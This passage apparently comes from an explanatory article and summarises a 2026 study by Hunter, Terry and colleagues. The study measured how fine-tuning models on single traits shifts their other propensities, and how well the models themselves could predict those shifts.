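Trained language models are harder to study in this way, because nobody wrote down their biases. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models on sets of 50 example answers, each set showing one of 24 traits such as cooperation, and measured how the other traits changed. They also asked each model to predict these changes, a different task from describing its own behaviour, the subject of *Strangers to Themselves* (2026). The models predicted the direction correctly 60% of the time, and their predictions correlated with the measured changes at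 only about 0.24. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, did slightly better, at 64% and about 0.35, after reading the test materials but not the results. The changes in the other two models after the same training were much better predictors, with a correlation of 0.71. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of model, trait and training method only once and used a single language model to score the answers, so Claude Opus 5.5's small advantage may not mean much. The larger gap suggests that training a different model on the same examples reveals more about how a model will generalise than asking the model itself.
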